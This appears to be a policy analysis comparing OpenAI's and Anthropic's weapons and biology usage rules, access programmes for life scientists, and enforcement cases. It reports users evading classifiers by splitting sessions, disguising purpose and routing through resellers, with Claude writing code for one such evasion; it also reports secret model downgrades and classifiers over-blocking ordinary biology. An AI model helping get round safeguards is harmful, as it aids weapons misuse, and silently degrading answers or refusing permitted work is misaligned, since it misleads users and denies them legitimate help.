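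The merger did not affect the weapons ban, because OpenAI had already put it in the universal rules, which developers had to follow along with their own. But a merger can extend other rules without changing their wording, since a restriction that once applied only to developers may then apply to anyone who uses ChatGPT.

OpenAI's October policy dropped some of the material for developers. Lunar AI (2024), another company that adapted OpenAI's text, kept a passage in its copy telling developers that they are responsible for how their users interact with the technology. The October policy has no equivalent passage and mentions only that OpenAI gives developers moderation tools and guidance "so they can support their end users". The old passage was a useful reminder to companies whose customers might ask about pathogens that they were responsible for handling those questions.

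OpenAI also removed its rules for GPT builders. According to Bai, these rules banned asking users for sensitive identifiers, acting for them without permission, misrepresenting what a GPT does and building GPTs for children under 13. General items in the new list, such as those on deceit and privacy, cover some of this conduct. The policy no longer includes the age limit for GPTs or the specific penalties Bai quotes, such as a ban from the GPT Store.

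Some of OpenAI's rules are still in other documents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) contain separate provisions for particular products, which take precedence over a customer's main agreement if the two conflict. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* (2026), published in May, set out what merchants may not sell through its shopping features and require them to follow the usage policy too. A developer building a laboratory assistant on GPT-5 also has to know about the warnings and user identifiers described in OpenAI's developer documentation, which none of these documents replaces. The usage policy's single list is easier to read than the earlier three parts, but a developer who reads only that list will miss the procedure most likely to result in them losing access.

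The merger may also have removed an exception for people who test safeguards. In Lunar AI's copy, the rule against getting around safety measures applies "unless supported by" the company. OpenAI's October policy bans "unsolicited safety testing" and, in a separate item, "circumventing our safeguards". The word "unsolicited" implies that invited testing is allowed, but the ban on circumvention has no exception, even though a biosecurity specialist whom OpenAI hires to look for jailbreaks can hardly do the job without circumventing safeguards. In practice, OpenAI's agreement with the tester presumably determines what is allowed.

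### Public since at least 3 October

Customers had at least 26 days' notice of the new policy, since a copy saved on 3 October 2025 already carries the effective date of 29 October. OpenAI put a banner at the top of the page announcing the recent update, with links to more information and to the previous version.

The prohibitions in that copy, including the weapons item, are the same as in a copy from 7 November. OpenAI corrected the introduction to say that it holds people accountable for "inappropriate use" of its services, where it had written "appropriate use". It also removed the banner, which linked to the older policy. A customer who heard about the changes in November and opened the page would have found the new rules and a one-sentence changelog entry, but no direct way to compare the new rules with the old ones.

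OpenAI's changelog dates the rewrite 29 October, when the policy took effect, but the early copy shows that the text was public weeks earlier. The rewrite still came after ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, though it was published at most eight weeks after GPT-5's release, rather than the twelve implied by the changelog date.

### A dispute about doctors and lawyers

Press coverage of the rewrite focused almost entirely on another item, which banned "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice," unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. On 3 November, Kang (2025) reported in *OpenAI Sets Policy Against Legal, Medical Advice*, for the legal news service Law360, that people could not use OpenAI's products to provide any legal or medical advice. The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay wrote that the updated rules explicitly forbade using ChatGPT for consultations that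 require professional certification, and that the chatbot would now give only general principles.

OpenAI denied that anything had changed. Karan Singhal, who leads its work on health, said that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand legal and health information. PPC Land found the same restriction on licensed advice in the March 2025 copy of the policy, which supports the denial. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* pointed to OpenAI's changelog, which gives no sign of a new approach to sensitive topics. By 17 November, Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) had called the update "more a change in wording" and noted that some lawyers had wrongly celebrated it as an outright ban.

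Other coverage made similar mistakes about rules closer to the subject of biological weapons. TechStory wrote that it was "clear now" that users could not try to bypass safety mechanisms, although Lunar AI's copy suggests that OpenAI had banned this since January 2024. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* described the ban on promoting suicide and self-harm as an additional prohibition, but the older rule also banned this, in the same sentence that covered weapons. Yona's *OpenAI Amends Usage Policies To Include Human Review Requirement for Legal Advice* more cautiously described the update as one that "appears to offer new guardrails".

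The weapons item drew very little comment. Bloomberg Government mentioned weapons development once, in a list of uses that OpenAI warns against to shift liability to its customers, and Baker Donelson did not mention it. The fullest discussion is a ConductAtlas archive entry, *Prohibition on Weapons Development Including CBRNE*, which describes the ban as covering any aspect of developing, procuring or using weapons and as "stated without exception". This matches the policy's wording, but ConductAtlas analyses these documents automatically, and it labels the item unique among 352 platforms even though its own archive has an entry on Anthropic's ban on CBRN weapons.

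Nobody seems to have compared the old and new wording of OpenAI's weapons clause. That is understandable, because millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health or a contract, and OpenAI already banned weapons. But Anthropic also had a weapons clause before August 2025, and The Verge still compared its old and new wording. The word "procurement" therefore seems to have entered every ChatGPT user's contract without public discussion of whether it covered lawful purchases.

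### The same ten words a year later

OpenAI announced its next revision on 21 October 2026, effective 20 November, and kept the weapons item word for word. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) does not mention weapons. The main changes it lists concern children and teenagers, high-stakes uses, national security work, training other models on OpenAI's output, and services that resell access to its models.

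OpenAI rewrote the item that had caused the confusion a year earlier. The 2025 version banned the "provision" of tailored professional advice, while the 2026 version bans "building or offering AI tools" that give others such advice. The new wording makes it much clearer that a patient who asks ChatGPT about a symptom has not broken a rule, but OpenAI has not made a similar clarification for the hunter.

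The revision comes closest to changing the weapons rule in its treatment of national security work. In 2025 OpenAI banned national security and intelligence uses that it had not approved, but approval under that item did not lift the separate ban on weapons. In 2026 OpenAI added law enforcement to the item. It also added a general paragraph saying that it may exempt particular partners from "certain restrictions". OpenAI does not list these restrictions, so they could include the weapons ban. ConductAtlas had described that ban as having no exception, but it may now have one, even though its wording has not changed.

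The policy covers all weapons in ten words, but its new section on training models uses about 200 to cover customers who use OpenAI's models to help build a competitor. That section lists the kinds of training material it forbids, extends the ban to work done for somebody else, and says what remains allowed, including research and benchmarking.

One explanation for the difference is that the two rules serve different purposes. Training a competing model is often legal, so the contract may be a customer's only reason to avoid it, and the companies involved have lawyers who will look for gaps. Making a biological weapon is a crime almost everywhere, so OpenAI needs the weapons item mainly to close an account without having to show that the user broke a law, and ten words are enough for that.

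OpenAI's record since October 2025 supports this explanation, because the company extended its safeguards to more models and accounts without changing the clause. The clause may also have stayed the same because a well-drafted general ban should not need revision every time a company improves its monitoring. The two explanations are compatible, since a clause broad enough to last is unlikely to give precise guidance.

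### What brevity gains and costs

Anthropic's much longer weapons clause names activities such as developing delivery systems, writing targeting software and evading export controls, most of which OpenAI's phrase "weapons development" already covers. OpenAI's wording also does not need an update when someone invents a new kind of weapon, and users who want to get around it have no list to check for gaps. Anthropic has had to rewrite its clause twice since 2024, and each rewrite created new problems in borderline cases, such as the quarry and the vaccine team that violate its 2026 text as written.

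A short clause can also have unintended effects, as the hunter shows. But its main drawback is that people doing lawful work close to what it prohibits learn very little from it. The policy doesn't specify when work on a pathogen becomes weapons development, whether ordering a controlled chemical counts as procurement, or whether purpose matters. Anthropic's 2026 clause is worse for some biologists because it forbids more, but they can at least see from it that making a virus more transmissible is a problem and ask the company about it.

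Customers agree to usage policies whether or not they understand them. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) points out that people must accept the terms of generative AI services before using them, and must then comply. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a 2024 comparison of developers' rules, distinguishes such policies from model cards, which may list uses a model is not meant for but do not legally bind anyone. OpenAI has put nearly all its detail about biology in model cards, while the policy that binds customers has only the ten words.

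A virologist who gets a vague answer from GPT-5 has little basis in the contract for challenging it. OpenAI lets users appeal mistakes in "enforcing policy", but a model that leaves out laboratory details is behaving as trained, and OpenAI has not accused the virologist of breaking a rule.

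## Access for life scientists whose work resembles the forbidden kind

When a model's biological safeguards prevent a full answer, scientists can ask the company to relax them. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered this to a few customers in 2025, and by late 2026 both ran application programmes for biologists. The programmes reach only some of the people the safeguards affect. OpenAI accepts only organisations, and Anthropic first opened its strongest model for biology to some organisations in the United States.

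### Purpose and content

Both companies' 2025 usage policies banned work on weapons, so whether a biologist broke the rules depended mostly on the purpose of the work. A classifier has only the text of a question, which can look much the same whoever sends it. Anthropic's August 2026 post on Claude Fable 5 gave two examples of why text is a poor guide to purpose. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

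Under verified access, a company judges the person making a request rather than the request itself. It cannot check a purpose typed into a chat window, but it can check that a laboratory exists, has biosafety controls and is proposing a project that fits its mission. These checks are still indirect evidence of intent. An employee of a respectable laboratory who wants to do harm would pass them, which is presumably why OpenAI, under its current terms, asks applicants about their controls on insiders.

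### Anthropic's exemptions and the Life Sciences Verification Program

In 2025, scientists who wanted an exemption from Anthropic's classifiers had to ask its API support team. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for developers, told those building scientific or dual-use applications that the company had "access control systems for vetted users", but gave no criteria for exemption. Anthropic advised everyone else to avoid biological topics if their product did not need them, and to resend blocked requests to Sonnet 4, which still ran under the older safeguards. The filters could also mistake encoded data, such as the identifiers programmers use to label versions of their code, for a disguised request, so they sometimes blocked people whose work did not involve biology.

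Falling back on an older model became a bigger disadvantage in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version of the same model, Mythos 5, to a small group. The health industry outlet HLTH (2026) reported that this group included "selected biology researchers". Everyone else's sensitive questions went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. By August, the blocked biology questions went to the newer Opus 5.

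On 27 August Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but limited those working in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. This meant a biologist could not use Fable for research, although a physicist with the same subscription could. Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which gives researchers up to $50,000 in credits per project, did not give biologists access to Fable either. According to its help page, Anthropic screens proposals for biosecurity risks but does not give successful applicants access to nonpublic models.

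Anthropic announced at the same time that it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, without saying how many. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's launch post for the next version, participants in this Life Sciences Verification Program get Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with safeguards meant for professional research and development. All the other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and is coordinating with it on admitting more organisations, including foreign ones, but the post does not explain the government's part in choosing participants. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, and *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the current version, directs life scientists to it.

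The same launch post gives some idea of what the excluded scientists are missing. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to 12 targets, a common early step in making a drug, and had outside laboratories test the designs. Nearly half worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. One target was a Nipah virus protein, and medicine and weapons research could use similar skills in this kind of work. Fable 5.1 passes molecular design to Opus, but Anthropic gave no success rate for Opus on the same task, so the size of the loss is unknown.

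### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI also started with its existing customers. Its help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, published after the ChatGPT Agent system card, described a scheme for select institutions that already had service agreements with the company. They applied through their account representatives, and OpenAI reviewed their biosafety and security controls and intended use. The models could give approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but still blocked weaponization "or other acute risks". In principle, a vaccine team at a university with a contract could get the laboratory detail that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to withhold. OpenAI admitted that its standard safeguards could create "high friction" for some researchers.

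In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI would reserve it for organisations that work on improving human health, do legitimate research and have strong security and governance. OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, calls it a limited release and states that organisations OpenAI turns down may be eligible later. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations with Enterprise or Business agreements can apply, as can academic laboratories at US universities through a separate plan. A subscription alone is not enough to get access. Through another scheme, Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI sponsors access for trusted developers building defences against biological threats.

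Organisations that want the ordinary models with fewer blocks apply through a different form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, show that they are authorised to apply for the organisation, and describe a research purpose that fits its mission. OpenAI's terms, which become part of the customer's contract, allow use "solely for legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized" research described in the approved application, with examples including vaccine development, diagnostics, genomics and supervised teaching.

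These terms work the other way round from a usage policy. Under a usage policy, customers may do whatever the company has not forbidden. Under the trusted-access terms they may do only what OpenAI has approved, so a laboratory that gets access for diagnostics and later takes up a different project has to tell OpenAI. The organisation also takes on duties that an ordinary customer does not have:

- OpenAI asks it to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees use of the programme.
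- It must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.
- Unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing, it must cover OpenAI's costs if its use of the access in breach of the terms harms someone else.
- OpenAI can suspend or end the access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

The table lists the main programmes at both companies. Neither company's programme documents give the number of participants.

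| Programme | Who can get in | What it opens | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exemptions, 2025 | Vetted developers who contacted support | Exemption from the classifiers | Case by case |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, 2026 | Life science professionals; for Mythos 5.1, US organisations at launch | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards | All other safeguards stay on |
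| OpenAI's Special Access Program, 2025 | Select institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use biology | Weaponization and other acute risks stay blocked |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research, 2026 | Vetted organisations | The ordinary models, for approved research | Nothing outside the approved application |
| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, 2026 | Approved business customers and US university laboratories | OpenAI's strongest models for life sciences | Approved users only |

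### What biologists complained about

The loudest complaints came when Fable 5 was released. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, wrote on X that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to the press report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Another user asked Anthropic to allow Fable 5 for laboratory management software unrelated to research. These posts don't show how common such blocks were, but Anthropic admitted that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described the result as "a flood of false positives".

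Anthropic responded with the August update. The company rewrote the classifier's training rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment on the changes, and retrained the classifier. The retrained classifier allowed everyday health questions, biology lessons and more clinical work.

OpenAI's customers had similar trouble. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, csernab wrote that since GPT-5.6 both ChatGPT and Codex had often blocked routine tasks such as debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results. A notice invited eligible researchers to apply for Trusted Access, which csernab thought was available only in the US, or hard for individuals to get. The replies linked to the application form but did not address either concern. csernab was right to worry about access for individuals,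 because the applicant has to be an organisation, but it is less clear whether location matters. OpenAI restricts GPT-Rosalind's academic plan to US universities, but its published terms for the ordinary models contain no such restriction.

Nobody appears to have published a measured rate for blocks on working biologists. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's trial of rapid retraining, in which the test system wrongly blocked about one in five graduate-level biology questions. Anthropic's claim of an 85% improvement in August is hard to apply to researchers because the company has described it in two ways. In August, it described a cut in all biology-related fallbacks, meaning requests that Fable passes to another model. In the launch post for Fable 5.1, it described a cut in blocks on harmless requests about "elementary biology and medical questions". Under either description, most of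 the benefit went to patients, students and clinicians.

The rate of wrongly blocked requests is also a poor measure for researchers because it leaves out blocked dual-use requests. Anthropic means the classifier to block these along with harmful ones, and counts a block as a mistake only if the request was harmless. If the classifier stops a virologist's question about growing a virus for a vaccine, that block does not appear in the error rate. Anthropic could therefore report a low error rate while the model remained useless to virologists.

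Anthropic's billing follows the same logic. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. It wants to make organised attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and says biology is among the categories with the lowest rates of wrong blocks. The vaccine researcher may well pay for the blocked question and again for the answer from Opus, although Anthropic credits part of the cost of switching.

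The help page also shows how a biologist can trigger a block without asking anything sensitive. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a published virology paper may trigger one. If the user switches back to Fable, the original text is still in the conversation and can trigger the block again.

### The hidden downgrades on Claude Fable 5

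The requests that Anthropic quietly downgraded in June 2026 concerned the development of advanced AI, not biology. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, explains that Anthropic disclosed the practice in a 319-page system card. Someone using Fable 5 to build a competing AI system could receive answers from a less capable model without being told. The press report that quotes Unutmaz also describes the concealed measures as aimed at rival developers. His complaint is further evidence that biology requests were not secretly downgraded, since he could see that the model had flagged the word "cancer".

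AI researchers were angry mainly about the secrecy, and Fortune (2026) reported that AI safety experts joined open-source researchers in objecting. Some coverage confused this backlash with biologists' complaints about the rerouting of their questions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* attributed the AI researchers' backlash to Anthropic's rerouting of questions in several areas, including biological and chemical research, which did take place.

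On 10 June, one day after the release, Anthropic agreed to make the AI-development safeguards visible. Users would see each switch to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. A spokesperson apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that the classifiers might wrongly block more requests while the company refined them. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, pointing out that its terms forbid using Claude to create competing systems and arguing that foreign adversaries should not be able to use Claude to catch up with American chips and software.

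The June reversal changed nothing for biologists, whose relief came with the August update. They would have had good reason to object to hidden switching, because a scientist who unknowingly gets an analysis from a weaker model may blame its errors on the experiment, or publish them. If the switch is visible, the scientist at least knows to check the answer or use another tool.

### What the November 2026 policies changed

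In its current usage policy, Anthropic names the Life Sciences Verification Program and writes that it "may offer" programmes with adjusted safeguards for certain dual-use work, subject to each programme's eligibility rules. This does not entitle anyone to admission. Anthropic had been exempting vetted users since 2025 and had enrolled scientists in the new programme by August, so the November text did not change anyone's access when it took effect, but it made the route easier to find for biologists who would not have thought to write to API support.

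The same paragraph includes an assurance that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". This matters to a laboratory whose account trips the classifier every day, and it would help a researcher explain the blocks to an employer. But Anthropic was already treating blocks this way. Its help page, from around September, advised blocked users to edit their message and try again. The words "by itself" also leave the company free to count repeated blocks as evidence when it has other grounds for suspicion.

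The programme behind these two changes of wording has a practical effect, because a vetted laboratory can now do things with Claude that an equally honest one outside the programme cannot. But the programme is incomplete, since it relaxes the safeguards and not the weapons clause. A team that joins to study how a virus might escape a vaccine could get full answers and, on a literal reading, breach the policy by using them. Anthropic is very unlikely to punish a customer for work it has vetted, and the programme's own agreement may settle the point, but Anthropic could have removed the doubt by adding one sentence to the policy.

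OpenAI does not have this problem because its usage policy never banned vaccine research. The policy still applied in full to the special access programme of 2025. The changes for an approved laboratory are in the terms attached to the application, which give it more capable help and heavier duties.

Those terms also give OpenAI a new way to act against dishonest customers. Lying on the application form is a material breach of contract whatever the work turns out to be, whereas lying about vaccine research in a chat breaks the weapons rule only if the real work is on a weapon, which OpenAI would have trouble proving. Anthropic's usage policy can have a similar effect because it forbids using Claude to misrepresent professional credentials, but that ban is aimed at fraud in general and may not cover a false statement on an application.

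Vaccine and drug researchers also do not need the exemptions for particular partners that OpenAI added to its usage policy in November. These could matter to a biodefence developer who has to reproduce part of a threat to test a defence. The trusted-access terms for biology do not mention the exemptions, so such a developer would have to ask OpenAI whether admission to the programme also brings one.

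## What enforcement shows about the written rules

The companies' records of which customers they acted against, and why, are the best evidence of whether the new wording changed anything for users, but those records are limited. The most detailed is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report that includes eleven cases involving weapons or dangerous biology. When describing individual bans, Anthropic cited its usage policy in only two of the eleven cases, neither biological. In the biological cases, it cited its rules on which countries may use Claude, or no particular rule.

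### Anthropic's enforcement sentences

Each version of Anthropic's usage policy states near the top what the company may do about violations. The 2025 wording in the table comes from a quotation in ConductAtlas' archive entry *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*.

| In force from | When Anthropic may act against a user | What it may do to the account | What it may do to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
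| 15 September 2023 | If it "discovers" a violation | Warn, adjust safety settings, suspend | Not mentioned |
| 6 June 2024 | If it "learns" of a violation | Throttle, suspend, terminate | Not mentioned |
| 15 September 2025 | If it "learns" of a violation | Throttle, suspend, terminate | Block or modify it, when the input violates the policy |
| 12 November 2026 | If it suspects a violation | Warn, throttle, limit, suspend, terminate | Block or limit it, whether or not the user has violated the policy |

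Anthropic's policy listed warnings in 2023, left them out in 2024, and listed them again in 2026. The company seems to have kept them as an option in the meantime. In January 2026, when the policy did not mention warnings, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a page of enforcement figures, included them among the actions the company might take.

The 2025 sentence about blocking answers also came after the practice it described, as Anthropic's classifiers had been blocking answers since May. It was also inaccurate, because it tied blocking to inputs that violate the policy, while the classifiers also stopped questions that the policy allowed. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), published in February, still described the classifiers as detecting "specific types of policy violations". The November text corrects this by stating that a block does not by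 itself mean the user has broken a rule. It also replaces the word "modify" with "limit". ConductAtlas had read "modify" as allowing Anthropic to change answers without telling the user, and "limit" could still cover some of the same conduct.

The move from "learn" to "suspect" matters more. Under the old wording, a customer who lost an account by mistake could argue that Anthropic had not met its own condition for acting. Anthropic now needs only to suspect that the customer "may have violated" the policy. Suspicion is often all a company can have about a biologist, and Anthropic may well have been acting on it already. But the contract now explicitly allows this, which weakens the position of anyone who disputes a ban.

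### Five biological cases

Anthropic published its report on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The report covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, so the weapons clause of September 2025 applied throughout. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and said they were not typical, so they don't show how common any kind of misuse is. It wrote that it knew of no company that had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons development.

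| Case | What the classifiers did | Reason given for the ban |
|---|---|---|
| A grant proposal to alter a mosquito-borne virus, sent through a reseller's platform | Blocked every exchange about the proposal | No rule named, but the platform evaded regional blocks |
| Several weeks of planning for bird flu experiments | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | No rule named, but the researcher was in an unsupported region |
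| A grant proposal on how poxviruses evade immunity, written through a reseller | Allowed it | No rule named, but the reseller hid its customers' traffic |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them | Largely allowed it | Evading regional restrictions |
| The redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed it | Violating the Supported Regions Policy |

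Anthropic based these bans on its Supported Regions Policy, which sets out where it offers its services. The policy was convenient because Anthropic could apply it without deciding what the research was for. The 2025 weapons clause would have required that decision, since it covered changes to a pathogen only as part of developing a weapon. Anthropic described the people involved as working scientists and did not assert that they intended harm. It also withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot form their own view.

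The text in force since November fits these cases much better, because its item on biological agents does not require a weapons purpose. The projects on the mosquito-borne virus and bird flu would break it. Read literally, the item would also prohibit the poxvirus proposal, even though the plan was to weaken the virus. The two toxin projects are less certain, since the item would cover them only if the researchers were changing one of the properties it lists, such as lethality.

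Anthropic has also tightened the rule it relied on. In 2024 its usage policy banned giving people in unsupported regions access to Claude. The current policy also bans people from using Claude in violation of the Supported Regions Policy, and bans unauthorised resale and proxy services. A scientist who uses a foreign server to hide that they are in an unsupported region now breaks the usage policy, whatever they are researching.

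The cases also test the idea that enforcement depends mainly on classifiers. It did in the mosquito-borne virus case, where a classifier block prompted the investigation. Anthropic looked further because civilian researchers had written the proposal for work at a military institute. In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because the classifiers on stronger models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimated that the help was mainly clerical, and considered the case evidence that its safeguards push such users towards weaker models. However, moving to a weaker model was not suspicious in itself, since Anthropic had recommended it to blocked developers.

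The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. A customer of the reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft the whole poxvirus proposal in about an hour, including its central hypothesis and experimental design. Anthropic said the classifiers allowed this because the research was dual-use and explicitly about weakening the virus. The classifiers also allowed most of the toxin work, because Anthropic built them to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential, whereas these customers were trained scientists working on new compounds, some of which could become medicines. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot both allow the benefits of such work and prevent the harm, and that the only safe way to offer its best biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

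Neither the written rules nor the bans kept the reseller's platform away for long. Anthropic closed the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities. The operator also began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners whose agreements prevent Anthropic from storing conversations, which makes this kind of misuse harder to investigate.

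Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. This count suggests the scale of the problem, but it leaves out everyone outside those institutions, including customers in countries where Claude is available.

### Six conventional weapons cases

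Anthropic placed three of its conventional weapons cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of these cases, customers used Claude to develop or design weapons systems, mostly by writing software. In the other two, they bought goods or gathered intelligence.

Anthropic banned a China-based user who was drafting specifications for a system to intercept torpedoes, citing both the Supported Regions Policy and the usage policy, "which prohibits weapons design and development". The weapons clause directly covered the user's work, so Anthropic didn't need to prove anything about intent. The 2024 clause would also have been enough for this ban.

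In the Yemen case, neither blocking requests nor closing accounts fully worked against a group that was developing guided rockets. Anthropic's safeguards stopped many of the group's requests, but it split its work across sessions and disguised its purpose. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to help work out why. By the time Anthropic closed its accounts, the group had built simulation tools that did not need Claude.

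A Russian case shows that a ban can extend to accounts that weren't used for the forbidden activity. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small freelance team building an autonomous drone swarm. Eight of them had been used only for ordinary freelance work unrelated to weapons. Anthropic wrote that disrupting such an operation meant banning every account it could link to the people behind it, so it apparently banned those eight too.

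The other Russian case is harder to match to the written rules. A buyer used Claude to get around European trade controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, including scientific instruments and aircrew oxygen equipment. Anthropic cited its usage policy as well as its regional rules, but did not say which part of the usage policy the buyer had broken. The 2025 ban on circumventing controls applied to weapons and their precursors, and aircrew oxygen equipment is not obviously either. The 2026 text names export controls but still applies them only to weapons. A general ban on illegal activity might cover the other goods, though the current one refers to laws "in your jurisdiction", and Russian law may not forbid evading European controls.

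The last case, about a Chinese editor who compiled public information on another country's microwave weapons, fits the clause even less. Studying a weapon is not developing one, although the editor also hoped to help reverse-engineer the weapons. Anthropic did not name the rule this customer had broken.

Anthropic also reported that it had recently launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. This automated blocking came about three years after the written rule, which dates from 2023. In biology, Anthropic began automated blocking before it wrote a broader rule in 2026.

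### Millions of bans and no figure for biology

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans every six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. Neither increase can be attributed to the rewritten weapons clause, because Anthropic counts bans under its usage policy, terms of service and regional rules together and gives no separate figure for weapons or biology. The new text also took effect in the middle of the first period, so the two rows do not compare the old policy with the new one.

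Some of the increase must come from networks of fake accounts. In its September report, Anthropic linked nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to one Chinese AI developer and 5,380 to another, but together these are less than 0.1% of the 11.4 million. It is unclear what most of the accounts had done. Appeals succeeded more often in the second period, which suggests that Anthropic also made more mistakes or became more willing to correct them.

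The page gives separate figures only for child safety. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. It could presumably count biological bans the same way. Publishing a very small number might reveal something about an investigation, but a range would avoid most of that risk.

Both companies also publish content moderation figures under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, but the figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's first report covers May to December 2025 and only some features of Claude.ai. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the whole year and several services, including ChatGPT, but not the API through which developers use GPT-5. OpenAI counts a warning as a suspension of service and may count several actions against one piece of content, so taking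 its suspension figures literally would overstate how many people lost access.

### OpenAI's threat reports

On 7 October 2025, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) announced in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024 for violating its usage policies. This figure counts networks of users, not individual accounts. The announcement lists four kinds of misuse (control or coercion by authoritarian governments, scams, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns) and does not mention weapons or biology. Nimmo and colleagues found that the people behind these networks were using AI to speed up familiar methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models.

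This count shows that OpenAI was already enforcing its older, vaguer rules against organised groups. It covers about 20 months and ends three weeks before the new policy took effect, so it cannot show whether the rewrite changed anything.

In an April 2026 post, OpenAI described how it handles individual users. The process is much like its 2025 biological enforcement, with automated flags, staff review and bans. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. The post lists weapons development among the forbidden uses but gives no numbers.

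Staff also assess whether a conversation suggests that the user may carry out an act of violence, separately from whether it breaks a policy. Someone could therefore be investigated more closely without having violated the weapons item. According to the Wall Street Journal, hundreds of people asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025. OpenAI has not published how many of them it banned.

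### Why outsiders cannot test enforcement

Outsiders can fairly easily measure whether a model refuses forbidden requests. Anthropic ran such a test itself when it released Opus 4. The result is weaker evidence than an independent test because the company used its own prompts and judged the answers itself, but the method is sound and anyone could repeat it with different prompts.

Testing what happens to the person asking is much harder. A researcher would have to open accounts, break the rules on purpose and record how long each account lasted. OpenAI's policy forbids unsolicited safety testing, and Anthropic's forbids jailbreaking without its authorisation. A researcher who went ahead without permission could lose accounts because of the study itself, which would also spoil the results, and asking for permission would alert the company to the test.

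Anthropic's September report refers to a different kind of test, in which its researchers measured how well models perform simulated weapons and intelligence tasks and found consistent progress. These results help show why a weapons rule is needed, but not whether Anthropic applies its rule evenly.

The most useful missing data are how many biology conversations the companies flag, how many of these their staff read, how many end in a ban, and which rule the ban notice cites. Without them, nobody outside the companies can tell whether a vaccine laboratory in a supported country has ever lost its account under a weapons clause.

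### Whether the clause matters

One view is that the written policy matters because it tells customers what is forbidden and gives the company grounds to remove those who break it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) form a contract that includes the usage policy, so a customer who breaks the weapons clause also breaks the contract. This worked as intended in the torpedo case. A written rule also helps customers, because a biologist who appeals a ban can argue that the work was not what the clause describes. The biologist would have less to argue if the company had just decided it did not want their business.

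The weaker part of this view is that written rules deter misuse by giving customers notice. The rules don't seem to have deterred any of the customers in Anthropic's eleven cases, and most of them tried to hide. People who read the policy and stayed away would not appear in a threat report, so a real deterrent effect could go unrecorded. But Anthropic did not mention its weapons changes when it announced the 2025 policy, and a rule that few customers have heard about cannot deter many of them.

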